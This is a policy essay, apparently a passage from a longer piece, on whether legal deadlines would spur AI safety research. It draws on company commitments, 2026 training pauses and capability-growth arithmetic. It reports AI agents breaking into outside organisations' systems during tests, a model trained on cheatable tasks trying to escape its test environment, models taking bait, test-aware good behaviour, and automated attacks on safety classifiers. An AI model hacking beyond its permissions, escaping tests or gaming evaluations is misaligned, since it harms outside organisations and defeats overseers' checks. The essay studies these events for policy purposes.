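Holden Karnofsky, who helped develop the idea of capability thresholds in 2023, explains it in the Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024). In his main example, the threshold is the ability to guide a novice through making a chemical or biological weapon. A company whose model can do this may release it only if determined users reliably fail to get that help, and may store it only where terrorists are highly unlikely to steal it. A company that can't meet these conditions has to wait until it can. It would probably have to pause training even earlier, when tests showed a model approaching the threshold.

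Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic had all published frameworks of this kind by 2024. *There is a solution to AI's existential risk problem* notes that the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio also recommended if-then commitments in the journal *Science*. The idea can appeal to people who disagree about how soon AI will become dangerous, because it requires safeguards soon if the danger comes soon, and little more than testing if it comes late or never.

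A threshold has a drawback as a spur to research, though, because a company does not know when it will reach it. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI concluded that its model Astra might have reached "Critical", the top level of cyber ability in its safety framework, and it confirmed this on 1 September (OpenAI, *Path to Astra*, 2026). A company that waited for the first warning would have had 25 days to find safeguards. OpenAI was better prepared because it had been strengthening its cyber protections since February, when it released the first model that it treated as "High", a lower threshold that worked much like an intermediate deadline.

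Thresholds are also hard to write into law. In 2024, California's legislature passed a bill that would have covered models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, but the governor vetoed it in September. That month OpenAI released o1, which got much of its ability from reasoning longer when used. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) write that the smaller version of o1 almost certainly fell below the bill's threshold, although it beat many larger models at mathematics and programming. They would rather regulate the large companies than individual models. A threshold based on measured ability avoids the problem with counting computing operations, but only if someone can measure the ability.

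The best-known proposal for a halt comes from the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group. Its open letter, which had more than 50,000 signatories when the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* reported on it, calls for a ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human abilities. The ban would last until there was strong public support and broad scientific agreement that developers could build it safely. *Retroactive If-Then Commitments* reaches a similar position from Karnofsky's starting point. It argues that models have already crossed or nearly crossed the thresholds people would have set in 2020, such as a model that appears to deceive its developers. It concludes that companies should pause because nobody knows the right safeguards.

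A halt would give companies a strong reason to pay for safety research, because they could not sell the next product without it. A halt would also be easier to maintain than a ban on something people already use, since existing models could stay on sale. But "broad scientific agreement" depends on people no company employs, and a company that doubts that agreement will ever be reached has little reason to pay for the research.

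In July 2026 more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a letter, "Pacing the Frontier". It says the world "lacks the technical and governance tools" to control the pace of progress across the industry (Fortune, 2026). The signatories asked the American government to support an international effort to build those tools. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* points out that they did not ask for a pause. They also did not propose a date or a threshold. In Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, argued that pacing means giving developers enough time to meet a reasonable safety standard, with no fixed delay.

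The Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank, considers "pacing" too vague and has tried to define it. The signatories were worried about AI systems that take over AI research and speed it up. IFP proposes that experts specify which kinds of automated research are likely to pose severe risks. If a company crossed the threshold, the government would give it incentives to move computing power and staff to other work, which could be making models safer, making society more resilient, or spreading existing AI more widely. The last option weakens the proposal as a way to force safety research, because a company could comply by serving more customers with the models it already has.

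### What company commitments have produced

In July 2023 OpenAI gave a new "superalignment" team four years to solve the main technical problems of controlling AI systems much smarter than people. It promised the team a fifth of the computing power it had already secured. Within six months the team had published research on whether a weaker model can supervise a stronger one, and OpenAI had offered $10 million in grants to outside researchers. The team's leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team with more than three years to go. Leike said the team had sometimes struggled to get computing power. The goal produced some research, but OpenAI faced no penalty for abandoning it.

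Anthropic's commitments have a longer record. Its 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy included a promise to pause if its models became dangerous before the matching safeguards were ready. The next set of safeguards, called ASL-3, was meant to stop people from stealing a model or using it to make weapons. Anthropic put them in place in May 2025. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Anthropic counts them as a success of the policy, along with the better classifiers (programs that block dangerous requests and answers) it developed.

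Karnofsky, who joined Anthropic in 2025 and led the rewriting of the policy, believes researchers prioritized the classifiers largely because of the policy. This is the most direct testimony that a commitment influenced AI safety research, though he promoted the idea and works for the company.

The next level of safeguards was generally understood to require protection against thieves backed by a government, and Karnofsky saw no plausible way to achieve that in time without pausing development, perhaps for years. He says the urgency disappeared, and staff were left to choose between projects that were unlikely to succeed and small improvements. He also felt great pressure to conclude that models had not reached the threshold, because reaching it would have obliged Anthropic to stop, though he does not think the company made unreasonable judgements. The European cosmetics deadlines also brought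 little progress on the hardest tests.

Anthropic dropped the pause pledge in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which took effect on 24 February. The new policy separates what the company plans to do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research organisation GovAI, notes that Anthropic kept all its existing safeguards. But Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* reports that many informed outsiders think Anthropic broke its commitments, and that some now regard any such promise by an AI company as worthless. A company that sets its own deadline can also relax it later, which is a simple case of the time inconsistency problem.

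In place of the pledge, Anthropic publishes a list of safety goals, most with dates. It hopes the list will act as a "forcing function" that gets departments to work together. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap* (2026) and its archive, *Previous goals* (2026), record what happened to each goal.

| Goal | Target date | Outcome |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Report on how long to keep customers' data | 1 April 2026 | Finished 29 March; no further dated goal |
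| Choose and start ambitious security projects | 1 April 2026 | Two projects under way by 2 April |
| First phase of a very secure research network | 15 May 2026 | Moved to 30 September, then largely achieved, without matching physical security |
| Prototype for checking which model produced an output | 30 September 2026 | Achieved |
| Train models in line with Anthropic's published principles, and check that they follow them | 1 October 2026 | Partly achieved, then retired |
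| Automated search for weaknesses that beats outside testers | 1 January 2027 | Finished 6 October 2026 |

The last goal in the table required real research, and Anthropic had only "moderate confidence" of reaching it. Anthropic pays outsiders to find ways past the classifiers that block help with biological weapons. It also tried its automated system on the same eight questions, against three generations of classifiers. The system beat the best human attempt in 23 of the 24 combinations of question and classifier generation, and matched it in the other. Anthropic defined success in February, before it knew the result, which makes its claim of success more convincing, but it also judged the result itself. It already had a method in mind when it set the date, so the date may have sped up the work without starting it.

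The goal Anthropic retired is the one closest to the hardest research. The company checked a sample of its training data against its principles and found nothing that its existing reviews had missed, so it stopped doing this routinely. It also tested its arguments that its models are safe, though less extensively than it had intended. It now wants more time to consider which goals would do most for alignment, the work of making models behave as intended. Anthropic could list the information security work it wanted done by a date, but it was unsure what the target should be for alignment.

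### What happened during the 2026 pauses

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while being tested on their hacking ability. Anthropic then found that its models had entered three organisations' real systems during tests. Both companies stopped some of their work, and Anthropic had already frozen part of its training in the spring. Much of this work was reinforcement learning (RL), in which a model practises tasks and earns rewards for success.

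| Company | Work stopped | Length | What had to happen first |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | Changes to the tasks used in training | About a month from April | Staff fixed and re-certified faulty tasks |
| Anthropic | Higher-risk RL tasks | Several weeks in summer | A monitor that could block actions; manual review for some tasks |
| OpenAI | RL on models meant for release | Two weeks in summer | More secure training systems and wider monitoring |
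| OpenAI | Its largest planned RL run | Until 28 August | New safety and security requirements |
| OpenAI | RL and internal use of its most advanced models | 11 days, to 1 October | Repair of flaws that AI agents found by trying to break out |

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) and OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) and *Path to Astra* provide most of the details. Press accounts such as Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) and The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* also rely largely on company statements.

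Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and some researchers left model training for safety work. Product teams stopped developing most new features. Each team had to meet strict criteria before it could return to its old work, and most had done so by early summer. The effort began in April, before the incidents became known, because the security team thought the company's exposure was growing faster than its defences. OpenAI estimates that running its new monitoring takes about 20 per cent as much computing power as running the models it monitors. It also moved safety and alignment research to the new secure systems first. Axios reported that OpenAI's head of safety systems and other senior safety staff had recently left.

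The effort these figures describe was more engineering than research. Most of the work applied methods that engineers already understood, such as isolating computers and watching what agents do, which was sensible after a break-in.

Both companies also published some findings. Anthropic trained a model on 80 tasks that it knew the model could cheat on, to see how this would affect the model's behaviour. In simulated cyber tests, the model tried to break out of its test environment and attack other organisations' systems. Anthropic's ordinary models did not misbehave as much in the same tests. This supports the view that cheating in training can lead to dangerous behaviour later, and gives developers a practical reason to remove faulty tasks. OpenAI set bait for its models during very difficult hacking tests. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual safeguards, went after the bait in 56 per cent of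 tests, and Astra never did.

It is unclear how much of this research the pauses caused. Anthropic had been building tools to detect cheating since an earlier model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, and OpenAI says Astra's improvement came from several long-running projects. Outside checks are also incomplete. In a review earlier in the year, the research groups METR and Redwood Research found new weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems. *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that OpenAI told the two groups it had patched the weaknesses that affected its working safeguards, but that the groups had not verified the repairs.

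Each pause worked like a small halt, with the company choosing the condition for ending it and deciding when that condition was met. A company could meet these conditions in weeks. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, proposes a stricter condition for the future. OpenAI wants structured safety documentation before any advanced RL run continues, ideally a full safety case, which is a complete, evidence-based argument about risk like those used for aircraft and nuclear plants. It calls full safety cases an aspiration because each new level of ability brings behaviour that is hard to predict.

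### The case for a deadline

No study has measured the effect of a deadline on AI safety research. Supporters of deadlines therefore argue from theory, other industries and AI companies' short record.

A deadline would create a more certain market for safety tools. OpenAI's estimate implies that a supplier whose monitoring worked equally well with half the computing power would save 10 per cent of the computing power that the monitored models use. At present the supplier could sell only to developers that choose to monitor their models, but a legal requirement would add the rest. The supplier would have to believe that the government would enforce the rule, and it would need access to models that developers guard closely. IFP suggests paying for some inventions directly, through prizes and public research programmes for technology that verifies what a data centre is doing. Inventors could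 then earn something even if the government never enforced a deadline.

The most persuasive argument for a deadline is probably that it would bind all rivals equally. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes companies that increasingly agree a slowdown may be necessary but feel unable to slow down alone. Anthropic gave much the same reason for dropping its pledge. Karnofsky doubts that the companies are in a true prisoner's dilemma, because he thinks some developers close behind the leaders would welcome a rival's pause as a chance to overtake. If he is right, voluntary agreements are unlikely to hold, which strengthens the case for a compulsory rule.

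Supporters also expect companies to hire earlier. The Carnegie Endowment paper reports that Anthropic said its security, misuse and research teams had to expand greatly to have a reasonable chance of meeting ASL-3 in time. Hiring matters because the field is small. Stephen McAleese's *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* estimated that about 600 people worldwide worked full-time on technical AI safety, twice his estimate for 2022. He estimated the staff of each organisation he knew of, so the total is rough, and it predates the reassignments of 2026. Spending is harder to establish because developers do not publish comparable yearly figures for safety research. IFP recommends a budget of at least 84 million dollars a year for the American government's testing centre.

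With so few trained people, a deadline one year away might mostly raise salaries and move researchers between employers. A deadline several years away would give universities and companies time to train more, but AI is improving so fast that the deadline may come too late.

### Objections and replies

There is no agreed test for whether an AI system is safe. Ball and Ramakrishnan write that researchers do not know how to measure many of the properties they worry about, or which of them would be alarming if they appeared. Even the weapons threshold is hard to test. The ideal test would be to give novices a model and see whether they could build a weapon, but that is out of the question. Developers mostly ask the model questions about biology or chemistry instead, reasoning that a model that does badly is far from dangerous. A good score is harder to interpret, because the model may have memorised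 similar questions, and even a poor score may only mean that the testers asked in the wrong way.

Regulators could instead set deadlines for narrower things that people can check. Anthropic's contest between its automated system and outside testers had a clear result, and testing whether a monitor catches a required share of planted violations would too. The law could also set a date for developing better tests, as the European Commission now does for alternatives to animal testing. This would leave the hardest alignment problems without a deadline, which seems right until somebody can say what meeting one would involve.

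Companies might also put their effort into passing the tests. A model could behave well only when it recognised a test, as the cars in Volkswagen's fraud did, without any engineer having planned it. Companies may also try to keep their models just under a threshold, and their staff can come under the pressure that Karnofsky described. Anthropic found that, even without a legal rule, its reviewers sometimes dismissed correct warnings about training tasks as false alarms. Independent evaluators with access to a company's internal systems would reduce these risks, as would checks on how models behave in ordinary use. Anthropic has committed to letting such evaluators work inside the company, and plans to propose by 15 December 2026 how governments could support them and protect their independence. Evaluators who depend on a company for access may still hesitate to fail it.

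The industry is also small enough for its firms to resist a deadline together. Ball and Ramakrishnan count only five to ten American firms that build the most advanced systems. If none were ready by the deadline, the government might postpone it, as Congress did for the railways. But these firms compete fiercely, and in the safety game a small chance of enforcement was enough to make competing firms prepare. The government could also enforce an AI deadline by blocking new models while leaving old ones on sale, which would disrupt the public much less than stopping trains. Recent events make that threat more believable. Fortune reports that Anthropic suspended two models for several weeks in 2026 to comply with export controls, and that OpenAI had to delay the full release of one of its models after officials examined its abilities.

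Companies might move their work abroad, or foreign rivals might continue while American firms waited. A rule on sales, like the European marketing ban on cosmetics, would cover any company that wanted American or European customers, wherever it trained its models. Such a rule would address the problem less well for AI than for cosmetics, because the incidents of 2026 happened during testing and training, before the companies released the models. Export controls on advanced chips could limit foreign rivals, and IFP recommends tightening them to give the United States more time, but they would do little about a rival that already has enough chips.

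The last objection is that safety research can make AI more capable. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers, began partly as a way to make models follow human wishes, and it helped turn language models into popular products. If a deadline produced more work of this kind, it could speed up the progress that worries the deadline's supporters. Some overlap is unavoidable, since a more reliable model is usually more useful. But companies already have a commercial reason to do research that improves their products. A deadline would therefore make the most difference to work that brings in no extra customers, such as monitoring a company's own AI agents, and legislators could write the deadline to cover that work specifically.

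### Nine doublings in three years

Rock absorbed radio signals as well at the end of the coal mines' three-year lead time as at the start, but AI could change a great deal in three years. Researchers measure AI progress partly by the length of the tasks a model can complete, defined as the time a skilled person would need for them. Anthropic wrote in *When AI builds itself* (2026) that this length doubles roughly every four months. IFP gives about seven months for software tasks. METR, which developed the measure, calculated 89 days in *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), using models released since 2024.

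If *L* is the lead time and *D* is the doubling time, task length grows by a factor of 2^(*L*/*D*) before the deadline. With a doubling time of four months and a lead time of three years, task length doubles nine times, which is a factor of 512.

| Lead time | Doubling every 7 months | Every 4 months | Every 3 months |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 year | 3 | 8 | 16 |
| 2 years | 11 | 64 | 256 |
| 3 years | 35 | 512 | 4,096 |

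Suppose that models can now complete tasks that take a person 16 hours. After three years at the four-month rate, they could complete tasks that take about four years of full-time work, compared with about 14 weeks at the seven-month rate. Neither figure is a forecast, because METR considers its measurements unreliable beyond 16 hours and the trend could slow down or speed up. Danger also doesn't grow in proportion to the length of the tasks a model can complete. But a three-year lead time would be awkward even at the slowest rate in the table, because legislators would have to choose safeguards for systems very different from the ones they know. For example, a rule written in early 2023, when the main products were chatbots, would probably not have covered agents breaking out of a test.

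A series of shorter deadlines, six to twelve months apart, would help if each required something achievable. *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency* (Karnofsky, 2024) argues that companies should introduce risk controls early and improve them through use, as they do with their products, and frequent deadlines would suit this approach. But companies would concentrate on work they could finish within the year, just as mine-safety researchers concentrated on work they could finish in three years when Congress gave them that long. Longer research would need separate funding.

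AI may also shorten the research itself. Anthropic's automated system took 24 to 48 hours to find weaknesses that had taken outside testers weeks or months, though it does not repair them. IFP describes another experiment in which Anthropic's models and two human researchers spent about the same time, five to seven days, on an unsolved problem in AI safety. The models improved performance by 97 per cent and the researchers by 23 per cent. Both results are Anthropic's own, and both came from work with a measurable outcome, which is easier to automate than deciding what safety requires.

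Suppose, as a rough illustration, that a safeguard needs two years of research and then a year of independent testing and official approval. If AI makes the research five times as fast, the whole process takes about 17 months instead of 36. At the four-month doubling rate, the length of task AI can complete would grow 18-fold in that time instead of 512-fold. Even if the research were instant, testing and approval would still take a year, during which task length would grow 8-fold. A year may be optimistic, since the new skin allergy tests took much longer to win international acceptance.

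Automation could also speed up the development of more capable models. Anthropic's systems already outperform people at making AI training run faster when both have the same fixed time. According to IFP, the evaluation group Epoch AI had seen no recent acceleration in overall capabilities by August 2026, though Anthropic reports a faster trend from its own tests. If automation cut the doubling time from four months to two, the growth over those 17 months would be about 340-fold, and most of the advantage would be gone. Automated research therefore helps with the timing problem only if it speeds up safety work considerably more than everything else. That depends largely on how companies divide their computing power, which IFP's proposal is meant to change.
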